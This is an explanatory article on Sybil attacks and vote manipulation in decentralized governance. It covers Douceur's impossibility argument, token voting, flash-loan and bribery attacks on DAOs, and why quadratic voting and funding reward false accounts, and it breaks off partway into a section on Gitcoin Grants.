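# Sybil resistance in decentralized governance and what it suggests for voters that can be copied

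## What a Sybil attack is and why open voting systems invite it

In a Sybil attack, one actor presents several identities to a system that counts its participants, and the system counts each identity as a separate participant. Suppose an online club puts a motion to its members and allows one vote per account. Nine hundred people vote no, each from a single account. One man votes yes from a thousand accounts he has opened, and the motion passes by 1,000 to 900. He didn't steal any passwords or alter the tally. The club's software counted the accounts correctly, but the club wanted to know how many people supported the motion.

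*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 workshop paper by the computer scientist John Douceur, brought the name into use. Brian Zill had suggested it to him, after the book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman with multiple personalities. The practice is older than the name. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, by Levine, Shields and Margolin, mentions an earlier term, "pseudospoofing", and describes people who rigged online polls by voting from several network addresses, companies that used false identities to raise their customers' Google rankings, and spammers who opened free email accounts in bulk. The number of false identities an attacker needs varies widely. The man in the club needed 901, while two are enough for one attack on anonymity in Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, according to the same survey.

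Organizations that vote on a blockchain are especially vulnerable to Sybil attacks because anyone can take part without giving a name, and the votes often control money.

### Entities, identities and wallets

An entity is an actual participant, whether a person or a machine, and an identity is the name, key or account that represents it in a system. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) uses the words in much this way and notes that a system may be unable to tell whether two identities share a controller. In that case, the system's designers can only estimate how many entities are behind the identities it counts.

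In Douceur's example, a user creates an identity by generating a private key, which she keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check her signatures. A hash of the public key (a short string of digits that a program computes from it) serves as her name. Nobody else can sign under that name, and she can reuse it as often as she likes. She can also generate a second pair of keys, which gives her a second name.

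A blockchain account is almost exactly this object. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without a central operator, and many voting organizations run on one called Ethereum. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page on the project's own site, software picks a private key at random, derives the public key from it, and takes the last 20 bytes of the public key's hash as the account's address. Creating an account costs nothing, and a person can create as many as they want, according to Oettler's *Externally Owned Accounts (EOA)*. Most people call such an account a wallet, though strictly the wallet is the program that manages the account.

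Having a wallet is free, but every transaction on Ethereum pays a fee for the computing work it causes, measured in units of "gas". According to *Gas and fees*, the fee is the units of gas used times the sum of a base fee, which the network sets, and a tip to whoever adds the transaction to the ledger. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units. At a base fee of 10 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency) and a tip of 2 gwei, the sender pays 21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether. The fee is meant to keep people from flooding the network with junk or with programs that never end, but it does little to stop anyone who wants many wallets. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* put a simple transfer at under a cent in late November 2026, so a thousand of them would cost less than ten dollars.

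### How a DAO decides

Ethereum stores programs, called smart contracts, as well as balances. One common kind of smart contract keeps a record of tokens, tradable units that each belong to an address. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts, and its members make decisions by recorded votes. According to *What is a DAO?*, no one can spend the money or change the rules without a vote, and payment follows automatically once a vote passes. An early example, named The DAO, raised about $150 million in 2016 before an attacker exploited a flaw in its code. By the 2020s there were hundreds of DAOs, with billions of dollars between them, according to IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*. Some admit members by application or let them earn votes through work, but the usual method is token voting, in which each token carries one vote.

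Uniswap, a set of contracts through which people trade tokens, has a fairly typical procedure. A holder of UNI, Uniswap's token, has no say until she delegates her voting power to an address, either her own or that of someone she trusts. The tokens stay in her wallet, and Uniswap's *Glossary* notes that she can change her delegate at any time. Under the April 2026 version of Uniswap's *Governance Process*, somebody with an idea posts it on a public forum for at least seven days and then puts it to a five-day poll off the blockchain, where it needs 10 million UNI in favour. The binding stage comes next, and only an address with 1 million delegated UNI can start it. The proposal consists of executable calls to contracts (to transfer a sum to an address, for instance) and a description in ordinary language.

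After a two-day delay, voting opens and the contract takes a snapshot of balances that fixes the voting power of every address. Later transfers don't change it. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, the guide to a standard set of voting contracts, describes this as an important protection against double voting. Without it, a holder could vote, send her tokens to a second wallet, vote again, and repeat this until the poll closed, which would be a small Sybil attack. The snapshot prevents this even though the contract has no information about who owns which wallet, because each token is at only one address at any moment.

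Voting lasts seven days, and the proposal needs a quorum of 40 million UNI in favour. If it passes, it waits two more days in a timelock, a contract that delays decisions so that members who dislike the result can leave before it takes effect. Anyone can then execute the proposal. The process takes at least 23 days from the first forum post.

In December 2025 a proposal called UNIfication passed this way. It diverted part of the trading fees into a scheme that destroys UNI tokens to shrink the supply. The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025) reported more than 125 million tokens in favour and 742 against, and ForkLog quoted the exact figure for the yes side, 125,342,017, from Uniswap's founder. The 742 tokens may have belonged to one person or to several hundred, and the totals don't show how many people were behind the 125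 million either. To count members instead of tokens, a DAO would have to know which wallets belong to the same person.

### Douceur's argument

Douceur explained why that is hard, though he was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central server. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that one hostile machine cannot destroy it. These copies give no protection if a single machine is using several names to hold them all.

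He assumes conditions that favor the defender. Every message reaches everyone within a bounded time, and nobody can jam the network or break the cryptography. But participants know each other only through messages, so they can learn about a stranger only from a trusted agency, their own tests, or the word of other participants. Without the agency, they have only the tests and the vouching.

A participant who wants to check for herself that two applicants are different people can't rely on their assurance, since one person can write it twice. Douceur argues that the only direct proof is for the applicants to perform some task that a single entity could not. His main example is a puzzle in which the challenger picks a large random number *y* and asks for two other values, *x* and *z*, such that a hash of the three joined together ends in *n* binary zeros. With a sound hash function, no method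 is better than trying one value after another, so each additional zero doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single computation. If an ordinary computer can solve only one such puzzle in the time allowed, a hundred answers at once point to a hundred computers.

A single powerful computer can pass a test of computing power under many identities. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times her resources can solve it for ρ identities. If the weakest member of a club votes from an old phone and an attacker rents hardware five hundred times as fast, he gets five hundred votes. Making the puzzle harder doesn't help, because it shuts out the phone first. A test of computing power therefore limits false identities only where participants have similar resources.

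Timing matters as much. A computer that has finished one puzzle can start another. If the club admits newcomers whenever they turn up, and its puzzle takes ten minutes, even the old phone can acquire 144 identities a day. To prevent this, the club would have to test everyone at the same time, including existing members. *The fifteen year struggle of decentralizing privacy-enhancing technology* (2014) restates the requirement that participants do the demanding work in parallel, within a window too short for an attacker to do it in sequence.

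Douceur describes a partial solution that uses storage as the scarce resource. The challenger can give each identity a large block of data to keep and repeatedly ask for new excerpts from it, so an attacker can maintain only as many identities as he has disk space for. But honest participants must then devote most of their storage to the test.

Now suppose that the club accepts anyone for whom *q* existing members vouch. If *q* attackers are already inside, they can vouch for any number of invented identities. Fewer attackers are enough if they have sufficient resources. With *q* at five, a single attacker with the resources of six of the weakest participants can pass the test under five names, then use those names to vouch for any number of others. The timing problem also returns. If honest members test applicants at different times, a weak attacker can present a different name to each group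 of *q* members. Among 1,000 honest members, with *q* at 50, he can get twenty identities accepted by everyone. Douceur points out that a system that can survive when a third of its identities are hostile will, in this example, survive only if no more than a sixtieth of the entities behind them are hostile.

Without a central authority, the defender needs all participants to have nearly the same resources, everyone to test every identity simultaneously, and each identity to have more vouchers than there are faulty participants in the whole system. For a large network, Douceur calls these conditions "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable as system requirements". He concludes that only a central authority that vouches for a single identity per entity can prevent Sybil attacks in such a network.

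*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) still restates this result as the starting point for work on the subject. But the result covers only strangers who can exchange nothing but messages, and Douceur himself remarks that schemes for establishing human identities generally depend on some meeting in the physical world. It also proves only that an attack is possible, not that it is worthwhile for the attacker. Levine and colleagues found that a number of researchers kept proposing resource tests for that reason, to discourage attackers even if the tests could not stop them.

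The argument also does not rule out every kind of vote. Bitcoin, the first large blockchain, uses computing power, not the number of participants, to decide which version of its ledger is valid. Somebody with five hundred machines has the same weight under one name or many. This does not refute Douceur, because there is no headcount for a Sybil attacker to falsify.

### Certifiers, open and hidden

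A network can rely on a central authority even if its designers haven't noticed. Douceur points out that a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of addresses, and that one that uses keys in the hardware relies on whoever is responsible for the hardware. He warns that such a defence can collapse when the arrangement it depends on changes for unrelated reasons.

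Maleki and colleagues have since calculated how far a defender can overestimate an attacker's costs when each account requires some resource, such as a phone number, but one unit of the resource can serve several accounts. If a phone number costs *K* and can verify up to *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c* to set up, then *g* accounts cost *g*(*K* + *c*) with a separate number for each, but *K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc* with shared numbers, where the brackets mean rounding up. At invented prices of a dollar per number and ten cents per account, with five accounts to a number, a thousand accounts cost $300 rather than the $1,100 the defender expected. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculate that per-account estimates overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Another of their cases bears out Douceur's warning. In 2023 Tor raised the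 number of relays it allows at one internet address from two to eight. In their model, this cut the cost of capturing a quarter of one class of Tor's directory servers by between 8 and 72 per cent, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a relay.

A certifier that checked people instead of phone numbers would do better, if it could do the job. Levine and colleagues point out that Douceur offers no method of ensuring that each entity receives exactly one certificate. In practice, they say, somebody has to do this by hand or in person, at considerable cost, and then find and revoke lost or stolen certificates. States do this work with passports and identity cards, though not for everyone. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020), a review of attempts to manage without the state, cites an estimate that official identity documents are a problem for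 1.1 billion people.

### What a headcount takes for granted

Even a perfect certifier would secure only some of the four conditions that a vote by headcount relies on: there is someone behind each vote, she is counted once, she controls her vote, and she decides independently. This list is not standard and comes from no source, but it helps distinguish failures that are easy to confuse.

A housing cooperative can illustrate all four. Its hundred members vote online on whether to hire a certain builder, who wants them to say yes. He discovers that the register still lists a woman who died in the spring, and he votes with her login, so that vote has no real member behind it. Ana, who favours him, registered once under her maiden name and later under her married name, so she votes twice. Boris is registered once, but he sells his login to the builder for fifty euros, and the builder casts the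 vote. Carla and eleven of her neighbours have one login each and cast their own votes, but all twelve follow the instructions of a single adviser paid by the builder, so the cooperative mistakes one opinion for twelve.

Fixing one of these failures can leave the others in place. Checking the death register removes the first false vote but does nothing about Ana. Comparing the members' faces would expose Ana but not Boris, who really is the person he claims to be. A private polling booth would spoil Boris's sale, because the builder could no longer see how Boris voted, but Carla would still vote as the adviser told her.

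The literature has words for parts of this. Siddarth and colleagues ask that an identity be "unique", meaning that no two people share it, and "singular", meaning that no person has a second one. In discussions of Sybil attacks, "uniqueness" usually means that no entity holds more than one credential, which is their "singular". Levine and colleagues describe the failure that "unique" rules out, in which many people use one account, as when friends share a password to avoid paying twice. As for control, Siddarth and colleagues hope that owners will value a membership more than buyers would pay for it, but this depends on prices, not on a safeguard in the procedure. Running the accounts of many real, verified people is known as puppeteering, and a check for duplicates will not find it.

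Independence is the hardest of the four to define exactly, because it comes in degrees. Neighbours talk, and members who read the same newspaper may vote alike without cheating. A DAO's delegates openly vote with other people's tokens, and the holders can take that power back. How much shared influence is acceptable depends on the purpose of the vote. Carla's adviser does more damage to a vote meant to pool many separate judgements than to one meant only to find out what members will accept.

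Existing defences fall into three groups. Stake-based methods count money or another scarce resource instead of people, so opening a second wallet doesn't add a vote. Physical methods tie each credential to something a person has only one of, such as a pair of irises or presence in one place at a given time. Social methods infer which voters are real and distinct people based on who knows and vouches for whom.

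## Votes weighted by money: how token voting avoids the problem and what it costs

A DAO that gives one vote to each token doesn't need a test of uniqueness, because splitting tokens among wallets adds no votes. Somebody with 1,000 tokens has 1,000 votes whether she keeps them in one wallet or moves them into fifty new wallets of 20 tokens each. Moving them only adds fees. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, allow 65,000 units of gas for moving tokens into a wallet and 175,000 for delegating and voting from it. At 12 gwei per unit, as in the earlier example, using the fifty wallets would cost her 0.144 ether, compared with 0.0021 for voting from the original one.

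This works only if votes are exactly proportional to tokens. If a wallet's votes were the square of its balance, 1,000 tokens would give a million votes in one wallet but only 20,000 split evenly across fifty, so holders would gain by pooling their tokens in one wallet. If each additional token in a wallet added fewer votes than the one before, holders would gain by splitting their tokens across many wallets.

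In exchange, the DAO gives up measuring how many people support a proposal. One holder with a million tokens outvotes 999 holders with a thousand each.

Some blockchains use the same method to choose who may write to the ledger. Under proof of stake, as *StakeDag* (2019) describes it, the network picks holders at random to add blocks, and each holder's chance depends on how much currency they have. Somebody with 1 per cent of the stake can expect to add about 1 per cent of the blocks, whether she keeps her currency in one account or a hundred. In a variant called delegated proof of stake, holders elect a small committee of block producers, with votes in proportion to their coins. According to *Decentralized Applications* (2018), this variant resists Sybil attacks because it is difficult to win a seat.

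*StakeDag* names the loss of income and reputation as the main deterrent to misbehaviour by elected producers. That deterrent works better for block production than for a DAO's decisions. Other computers can check whether a block is valid, and voters can replace a producer who makes bad ones. But a proposal to empty a DAO's treasury may break no rule, and the contract transfers the money if the proposal gets enough votes.

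### Whether a stake makes voters careful

Defenders of token voting usually argue that holders bear the consequences of their votes. If holders wreck the organization, the price of their tokens falls. Companies give shareholders votes in proportion to their shares for similar reasons.

How well this protects a DAO depends on how much its treasury is worth compared with its delegated tokens. Suppose the delegated tokens are worth $10 million and the treasury holds $6 million in other currencies. Holders of 51 per cent of the delegated tokens, worth $5.1 million, can vote to pay themselves the $6 million. Even if their tokens then become worthless, they are $900,000 better off. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) put the danger point at a treasury worth half as much as the delegated tokens. They exclude the DAO's own token from the treasury because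 its price would probably collapse. Among the 26 DAOs they measured in early 2024, Ampleforth had a treasury worth about five times its delegated tokens, and Gitcoin was approaching the danger point at 41 per cent. They knew of no case in which existing holders had joined together to take a treasury in this way.

The defence also assumes that voters keep their tokens long enough to suffer from a bad decision. On 16 November 2023 somebody bought tokens of Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management project in decline since a hack two years earlier. Within about ten hours he delegated the tokens to himself, proposed to take control of the remaining funds, voted for his proposal and sold the tokens. Other holders narrowly defeated the proposal. Six days later a different account tried again with more tokens, and the opposition didn't have enough votes. The members' only remaining defence was an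 earlier proposal that would have put the funds permanently out of everyone's reach. Neither side wanted that, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

### Votes without ownership

An attacker can borrow tokens instead of buying them. He posts collateral, pays interest and later returns the same number of tokens, so the lender bears the loss if the price has fallen. In early 2022 Justin Sun, the founder of a blockchain called TRON, allegedly borrowed a large amount of MakerDAO's token to sway a vote. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, he returned it without voting after people noticed.

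A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower takes the money and repays it within a single transaction. If he can't repay, the whole transaction fails and has no effect. In October 2020 a project called BProtocol used such a loan to get MakerDAO tokens and speed up the passage of its own proposal, after which MakerDAO added safeguards. Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to keep a stable price, was still exposed to this kind of attack eighteen months later. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took a flash loan of about $1 billion, which gave him a two-thirds majority for one transaction, and used an emergency function to carry out his proposal at once. The proposal's description mentioned a donation to Ukraine. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

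A person can also rent votes without borrowing the tokens. Paladin Lending lets holders deposit tokens in a pool and collect fees. When someone pays to use the votes, a contract holds the tokens and delegates their voting power to him until the fee runs out. The renter can't sell the tokens, so he needs no collateral, and he loses nothing if their price falls. Feichtinger and colleagues found almost no tokens on offer there in 2024, too few for anyone to capture a DAO by this method alone.

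In the 2020 takeover of Steem, cryptocurrency exchanges voted with their customers' deposits. Steem was a blogging blockchain run under delegated proof of stake by twenty elected witnesses. In February, Sun bought Steemit, the company behind it, along with a large reserve of tokens, which Feichtinger and colleagues put at about 30 per cent of the supply. The witnesses feared for their independence and changed the software so that those tokens could not be used to vote. On 2 March, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with more than 42 million tokens. With their support, Steemit's new management replaced all twenty witnesses and regained the use of its own votes. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (2023), by Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, reports that this took less than an hour.

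The tokens belonged to the exchanges' customers, who had deposited them to trade. Changpeng Zhao, then head of Binance, said he had approved the change because he believed it was a routine upgrade, and that he had taken no money for it. By the next day Binance and Huobi had withdrawn their votes, as The Block reported in *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). But Sun eventually won control, and much of the original community left.

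Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called the episode a "de facto bribe attack" on coin voting. He argued that the exchanges gave depositors a convenient service and took their votes in return. Steem also tied voters to the platform by making them wait 13 weeks to withdraw tokens committed to voting. Because the exchanges had voted with their customers' tokens, this rule tied up the customers' money. Steemit's management promised an emergency change to shorten the wait to between one and three days.

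### The price of a majority

A majority of the votes cast is usually much cheaper than a majority of the tokens. In the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, holders voted with an average of 5 per cent of all tokens in the last five votes. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar figure from a 2024 study by Brett Falk and others. At that level, somebody with slightly more than 5 per cent of the supply can outvote everyone who normally participates, if he meets the quorum and the attack doesn't bring out more voters. Li, Xu and Duan (2023) studied three leading blockchains with elected block producers in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*. They found that holders had never used almost half of the coins in committee elections, and that some voters could change the result on their own.

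One measure of concentration is the smallest number of addresses that together have more than half of the votes. Feichtinger and colleagues found that this took sixteen delegates in Uniswap and only one in three other DAOs. In six DAOs, at least one account owned more tokens than all holders together had delegated, so its owner could have won a vote by delegating those tokens shortly beforehand. The number of people may differ from the number of addresses, because an exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens at one address, while a wealthy holder may use ten.

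This uncertainty can help an attacker even though extra wallets don't give him extra votes. Build Finance, a small DAO, lost about $470,000 in February 2022 to someone who used a vote to gain the power to create new tokens. His first proposal, on 9 February, failed after members raised the alarm in their chat channel. The next day he moved his tokens to another wallet and proposed it again. Nobody noticed, and the proposal passed. He then created new tokens and exchanged them for the other currencies in the token's trading pools.

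Something similar happened on a larger scale at Compound, whose DAO runs a lending service. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a vote there in July 2024. Over the previous four months, the attackers had used 29 wallets to acquire 563,790 tokens through four exchanges. They borrowed another 118,089 through Compound's own lending service. People on Compound's forum suspected that the attackers held about 325,000, less than half the true figure. Splitting the tokens among 29 wallets added no votes, but it may have helped to conceal how many the attackers had.

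Two earlier proposals by the same group had failed, and the number of votes against had fallen each time. On the third, the attackers waited, and 563,591 of the 682,191 votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, when opponents had little time to respond. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Casting decisive votes at the last moment is known as vote sniping. Compound's members later voted to give someone a veto.

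### Snapshots, delays and holding periods

DAOs have adopted timing rules to make such attacks harder, but each rule works against only some of them. The snapshot stops double voting, but once the contract has recorded a holder's balance, she can sell her tokens or return them to a lender and keep her votes.

The timing of the snapshot therefore matters. In 2023 an audit of Snapshot X, a voting system, found that the system used balances from just before somebody submitted a proposal. Only the proposer knew when that would be and could borrow tokens in time to have them counted. The developers moved the snapshot to just before the start of voting, which they could set far enough ahead for others to prepare.

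A delay of even one block, about twelve seconds on Ethereum, between the proposal and the snapshot stops flash loans, because the borrower has to repay within the same transaction. But one block doesn't give other holders time to learn of a hostile proposal and delegate their idle tokens. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, eleven waited between one and seven days and eight did not wait. A week gives opponents time to organize, though someone with an ordinary loan can still hold the tokens until the snapshot by paying another week's interest.

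Some designers have suggested weighting votes by token balances from long before the proposal. This would exclude anyone who buys or borrows tokens just before a vote, but Bennett and colleagues point out that an attacker planning a major theft can fund his wallets months in advance. Compound's attackers spent four months collecting tokens even without such a rule.

A holding period forces voters to bear some of the risk. Many DAOs require a proposer to keep a minimum balance until the proposal takes effect, and let anyone cancel it if the balance falls below the minimum. The first attacker at Indexed Finance fell below the minimum when he sold tokens, but nobody cancelled his proposal. Even when members enforce the rule, it covers only a fraction of the votes. Under Uniswap's thresholds, an attacker would have to keep 1 million of the 40 million tokens he needs for a quorum.

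Curve, a trading system, goes further and bases voting power on how long holders have locked up their tokens. This rules out flash loans and makes it expensive to buy tokens for a single vote. But it doesn't prevent bribery. Other projects routinely pay holders of locked Curve tokens to direct rewards towards their own trading pools, a contest known as the Curve Wars.

Preventing vote sniping requires a different rule. On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Three other DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. The remaining 44 had no such protection. A timelock starts after voting ends, so it can't affect the count, but it gives anyone with a veto time to use it.

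The veto has a mixed record. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Yuan Finance, someone had a veto but did not use it in time, and the attack succeeded. A veto also gives up part of what the DAO was for. Token voting let the DAO do without an authority to decide who its members were, but a veto makes their decisions subject to an authority's approval.

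### Buterin's criticism and the case for coins

Buterin has criticized coin voting since at least 2017. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, one of his arguments is that small holders have little reason to refuse a bribe, because their individual votes hardly ever change the outcome. Suppose a woman holds 100 tokens worth $10 each, and a proposal would halve the price. If it passes, she loses $500. But if her vote has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the matter, voting for the proposal costs her half a cent on average, so a $1 bribe leaves her better off. At that price, an attacker can buy 5 million votes from 50,000 such holders for $50,000, while buying their tokens would cost $50 million. If the proposal passes, the holders lose $25 million in total.

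These numbers are invented, but a September 2021 proposal at Venus, a lending project, closely resembled this scheme. Its author wanted to transfer control to a new group and promised supporters $29 million in tokens. The proposal passed, but the project's developers cancelled it. Every holder who voted for it had a stake in Venus, which was supposed to make them careful. Bribing a few large delegates may be simpler, since they vote with tokens they don't own. But Feichtinger and colleagues note that most delegates are publicly known, at least by a pseudonym, and would risk their reputations and possibly criminal charges by taking bribes.

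As long as nobody knows who owns which wallet, defenders of token voting have a strong argument against other ways of weighting wallets. Bennett and colleagues estimate that matching all the votes cast on an average Uniswap proposal would take about $303 million in tokens under one token, one vote, compared with about $75,000 under quadratic voting. This doesn't answer Buterin's objection, because $303 million is the price of the tokens, and someone who pays bribes needs only the votes.

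A better defense is to limit what a majority can take. In 2023 a large group of members left NounsDAO for a new DAO and took their share of the treasury with them. Where members have that right, an attacker who buys a majority can't seize the money of those who leave in time. But leaving is slow, and it helps less when a DAO controls something that members can't divide, such as the rules of a lending service. Buterin and others have also proposed basing some voting power on something other than coins. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has done this by adding a second chamber with one vote per citizen, so it has to decide who counts as a citizen.

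## Quadratic voting and funding: why favouring small holders rewards false accounts

Quadratic voting is a compromise between counting tokens and counting people. Each voter has a budget of credits and can cast several votes on one question, but v votes use v² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9. DAOs usually apply the rule by giving a wallet with w tokens √w votes. A wallet with a hundred times as many tokens as another then has only ten times as many votes.

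Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, who made the theoretical case for the rule, wanted votes to reflect how strongly people feel. In an ordinary vote, nine people who mildly dislike a plan defeat one person who badly needs it. Selling votes at a flat price would not help, because anyone who valued a vote above its price would keep buying, and everyone else would buy none. If each vote costs more than the last, everyone stops buying at some point, and people who care more buy more votes.

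Suppose winning is worth u credits to a voter and each extra vote has a chance q of deciding the result. An extra vote is then worth qu to her. After buying v votes, she would pay about 2v for the next one, so she stops when 2v = qu, or v = qu/2. If q is the same for everyone and no voter can noticeably change it, each person's votes are proportional to what she has at stake, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

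Suppose a plan is worth 1,200 credits to Dora, and stopping it is worth 100 credits to each of nine other members of her club. If q is one in fifty, Dora buys 12 votes and each opponent buys one. She wins by 12 to 9, and the club adopts the plan, which is worth more to its members in total than stopping it. But if one opponent opens four more accounts and casts one vote from each of his five, the plan fails by 13 to 12. He pays 5 credits for votes that would have cost him 25 from one account.

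Lalley and Weyl's proof doesn't cover this case. According to Bennett and colleagues, it requires each voter to have a single, verified and stable identity, and Lalley and Weyl themselves warned that high-stakes uses without central identity checks would be speculative and hazardous. A DAO also differs from their model because their voters spend credits, while a token holder keeps her tokens after the vote. She gives up almost nothing by using all her votes, so doing so reveals little about how much she cares. The rule appeals to DAOs mainly because it limits large holders.

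### What an attacker gains by splitting

Somebody who divides w tokens equally among n wallets has w/n tokens and √(w/n) votes in each. Altogether he has

n × √(w/n) = √(nw)

votes, which is √n times as many as he would have from one wallet. With 10,000 tokens in one wallet, he has 100 votes. If he moves them into a hundred wallets of 100 tokens, each wallet has ten votes and he has 1,000. An equal split is the best one, because a token adds more votes to a small wallet than to a large one.

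If wallets cost nothing to use, he could keep splitting his tokens to gain votes without limit. Tokens are divisible, so he could put a hundredth of a token in each of a million wallets and have 100,000 votes. In practice he pays fees for every wallet, and some supporters of quadratic voting have argued that fees, setup costs and minimum balances make splitting unprofitable.

Suppose each wallet costs him one token in fees. If he uses n wallets, he pays n of his 10,000 tokens in fees and splits the remaining 10,000 − n evenly among the wallets, which gives him √(n(10,000 − n)) votes. The product under the root is largest when its two factors are equal, so his best attack uses 5,000 wallets holding one token each and gives him 5,000 votes. He loses half his tokens to fees but has fifty times as many votes as an honest holder who started with the same amount.

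More generally, if A is his budget in tokens after any one-off setup cost and c is the fee per wallet, the same reasoning gives A/(2c) wallets with c tokens in each, and A/(2√c) votes. Doubling his budget therefore doubles his votes, from 5,000 to 10,000 in the example, while an honest holder who doubles her balance goes from 100 votes to 141.

Bennett and colleagues proved in 2026 that the same thing happens under any rule of this kind. Let f(x) be the number of votes that a wallet has for x tokens, where f is positive, increasing and concave (each additional token adds no more votes than the one before). A wallet with x tokens costs the attacker x + c, so he can afford A/(x + c) of them and has A × f(x)/(x + c) votes. Let κ be the highest value that f(x)/(x + c) can reach. If V is the most votes he can obtain, then

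V ≤ κA, and V/A approaches κ as A grows,

provided that some wallet size attains κ. The bound isn't exact for small budgets because he can't open a fraction of a wallet. For quadratic voting, κ is 1/(2√c).

Fees change only the slope of this line, because κ depends on the fee but not on the budget. Raising the fee from one token to 100 cuts the attacker's votes from 5,000 to 500. But even at the higher fee, he would have 50,000 votes if he had a million tokens, while an honest holder with a million would have 1,000. A minimum balance works similarly. If a wallet must hold 100 tokens to vote and costs one token in fees, the attacker can open 99 wallets with his original 10,000 tokens and have about 990 votes.

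Changing the shape of the curve doesn't help either. If a wallet with a given balance gets any votes, someone with ten times the money it costs can open ten of them. An attacker's votes can therefore grow at least in proportion to his budget under any rule that looks only at wallet balances. Bennett and colleagues mention that a fee that rises with each wallet a person opens could stop him, but to charge it, a DAO would have to know which wallets belong to the same person.

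### Fifty proposals replayed

To estimate what such attacks would cost, Bennett and colleagues took the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, at each of five DAOs: Uniswap, Compound, ENS (which issues readable names for Ethereum addresses), and Arbitrum and ZKsync (two networks built on top of Ethereum). For each proposal, they calculated how many votes the participating addresses would have had in total under several rules, and how much an attacker would have had to spend on tokens and fees, at the prices of the day, to match that total. The averages for two of the rules were as follows.

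| DAO | Token voting | Quadratic voting | Token voting cost divided by quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

Almost all of the attacker's power comes from splitting his money across many wallets. At Uniswap, the same $74,900 in a single wallet would give him only 1/259 of the votes he needed. By the formula above, about half the money in the split attack would go on fees, and he could sell the tokens he bought with the rest after the vote. Rules that favour small holders more strongly would make the attack even cheaper. If a wallet's votes were the fourth root of its balance, matching Uniswap's voters would cost about $1,300.

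The replay holds honest turnout fixed, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a visible attack might bring out more voters. That would raise the price of an attack, but probably not by enough to prevent one. The attacker's votes are proportional to his budget, so if honest voters cast ten times as many votes at Uniswap, he could match them for about $750,000.

The replay also leaves honest voters' tokens in their original wallets, although a DAO that adopted quadratic voting would give honest holders the same reason to split their tokens between wallets. If all the large holders did so, their votes would again be proportional to their tokens, and they would have spent a good deal on fees. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a DAO should use such rules only together with other measures, such as identity checks or a second chamber that votes by tokens.

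### The same weakness with donations

Quadratic funding applies the square root to donations. Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Weyl introduced it in 2019, and *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) traces it to some of the same theory as quadratic voting. A sponsor provides a matching fund, and members of the public donate to the projects they like. If the donations to a project are d₁, d₂ and so on, the project's claim on the fund is

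(√d₁ + √d₂ + …)² − (d₁ + d₂ + …).

A project with one donor who gives $100 has a claim of (√100)² − 100, which is zero. A project with a hundred donors who each give $1 has a claim of 100² − 100, or $9,900. The rule rewards the second project because a hundred small donations suggest that it is useful to many people. But if the single donor sends his $100 from a hundred accounts, a dollar from each, his project also has a claim of $9,900.

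The fund is usually too small to pay every claim, so the organizers scale the claims down in proportion. Suppose the fund holds $10,000, and the only project is an honest one with fifty donors of $4 each. Its claim is (50 × 2)² − 200, or $9,800, which the fund can pay in full. Then an attacker enters his own project and donates $1 to it from each of his hundred accounts. The claims add up to $19,700, so he receives about $5,025 and the honest project receives about $4,975. He also gets back the $100 he donated, because it went to his own project.

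Each false account in quadratic funding is worth more than the one before. The second $1 account adds $2 to a project's claim and the hundredth adds $198. An attacker therefore does best by adding false donors to a project that already has many real ones, where they may also be harder to spot. Even a modest number of false accounts brings in some money, whereas an attacker who falls just short of a majority in a vote gets nothing.

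### Gitcoin Grants and its false donors

Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software and other public goods, ran the longest test of quadratic funding. Software foundations, charities and companies supply its matching funds, and organizers vet the projects by hand before each round. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that the first round, in 2019, distributed $38,000 and the fifteenth distributed $4.4 million. The seventh and eighth rounds each lasted a little over two weeks, according to *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020).

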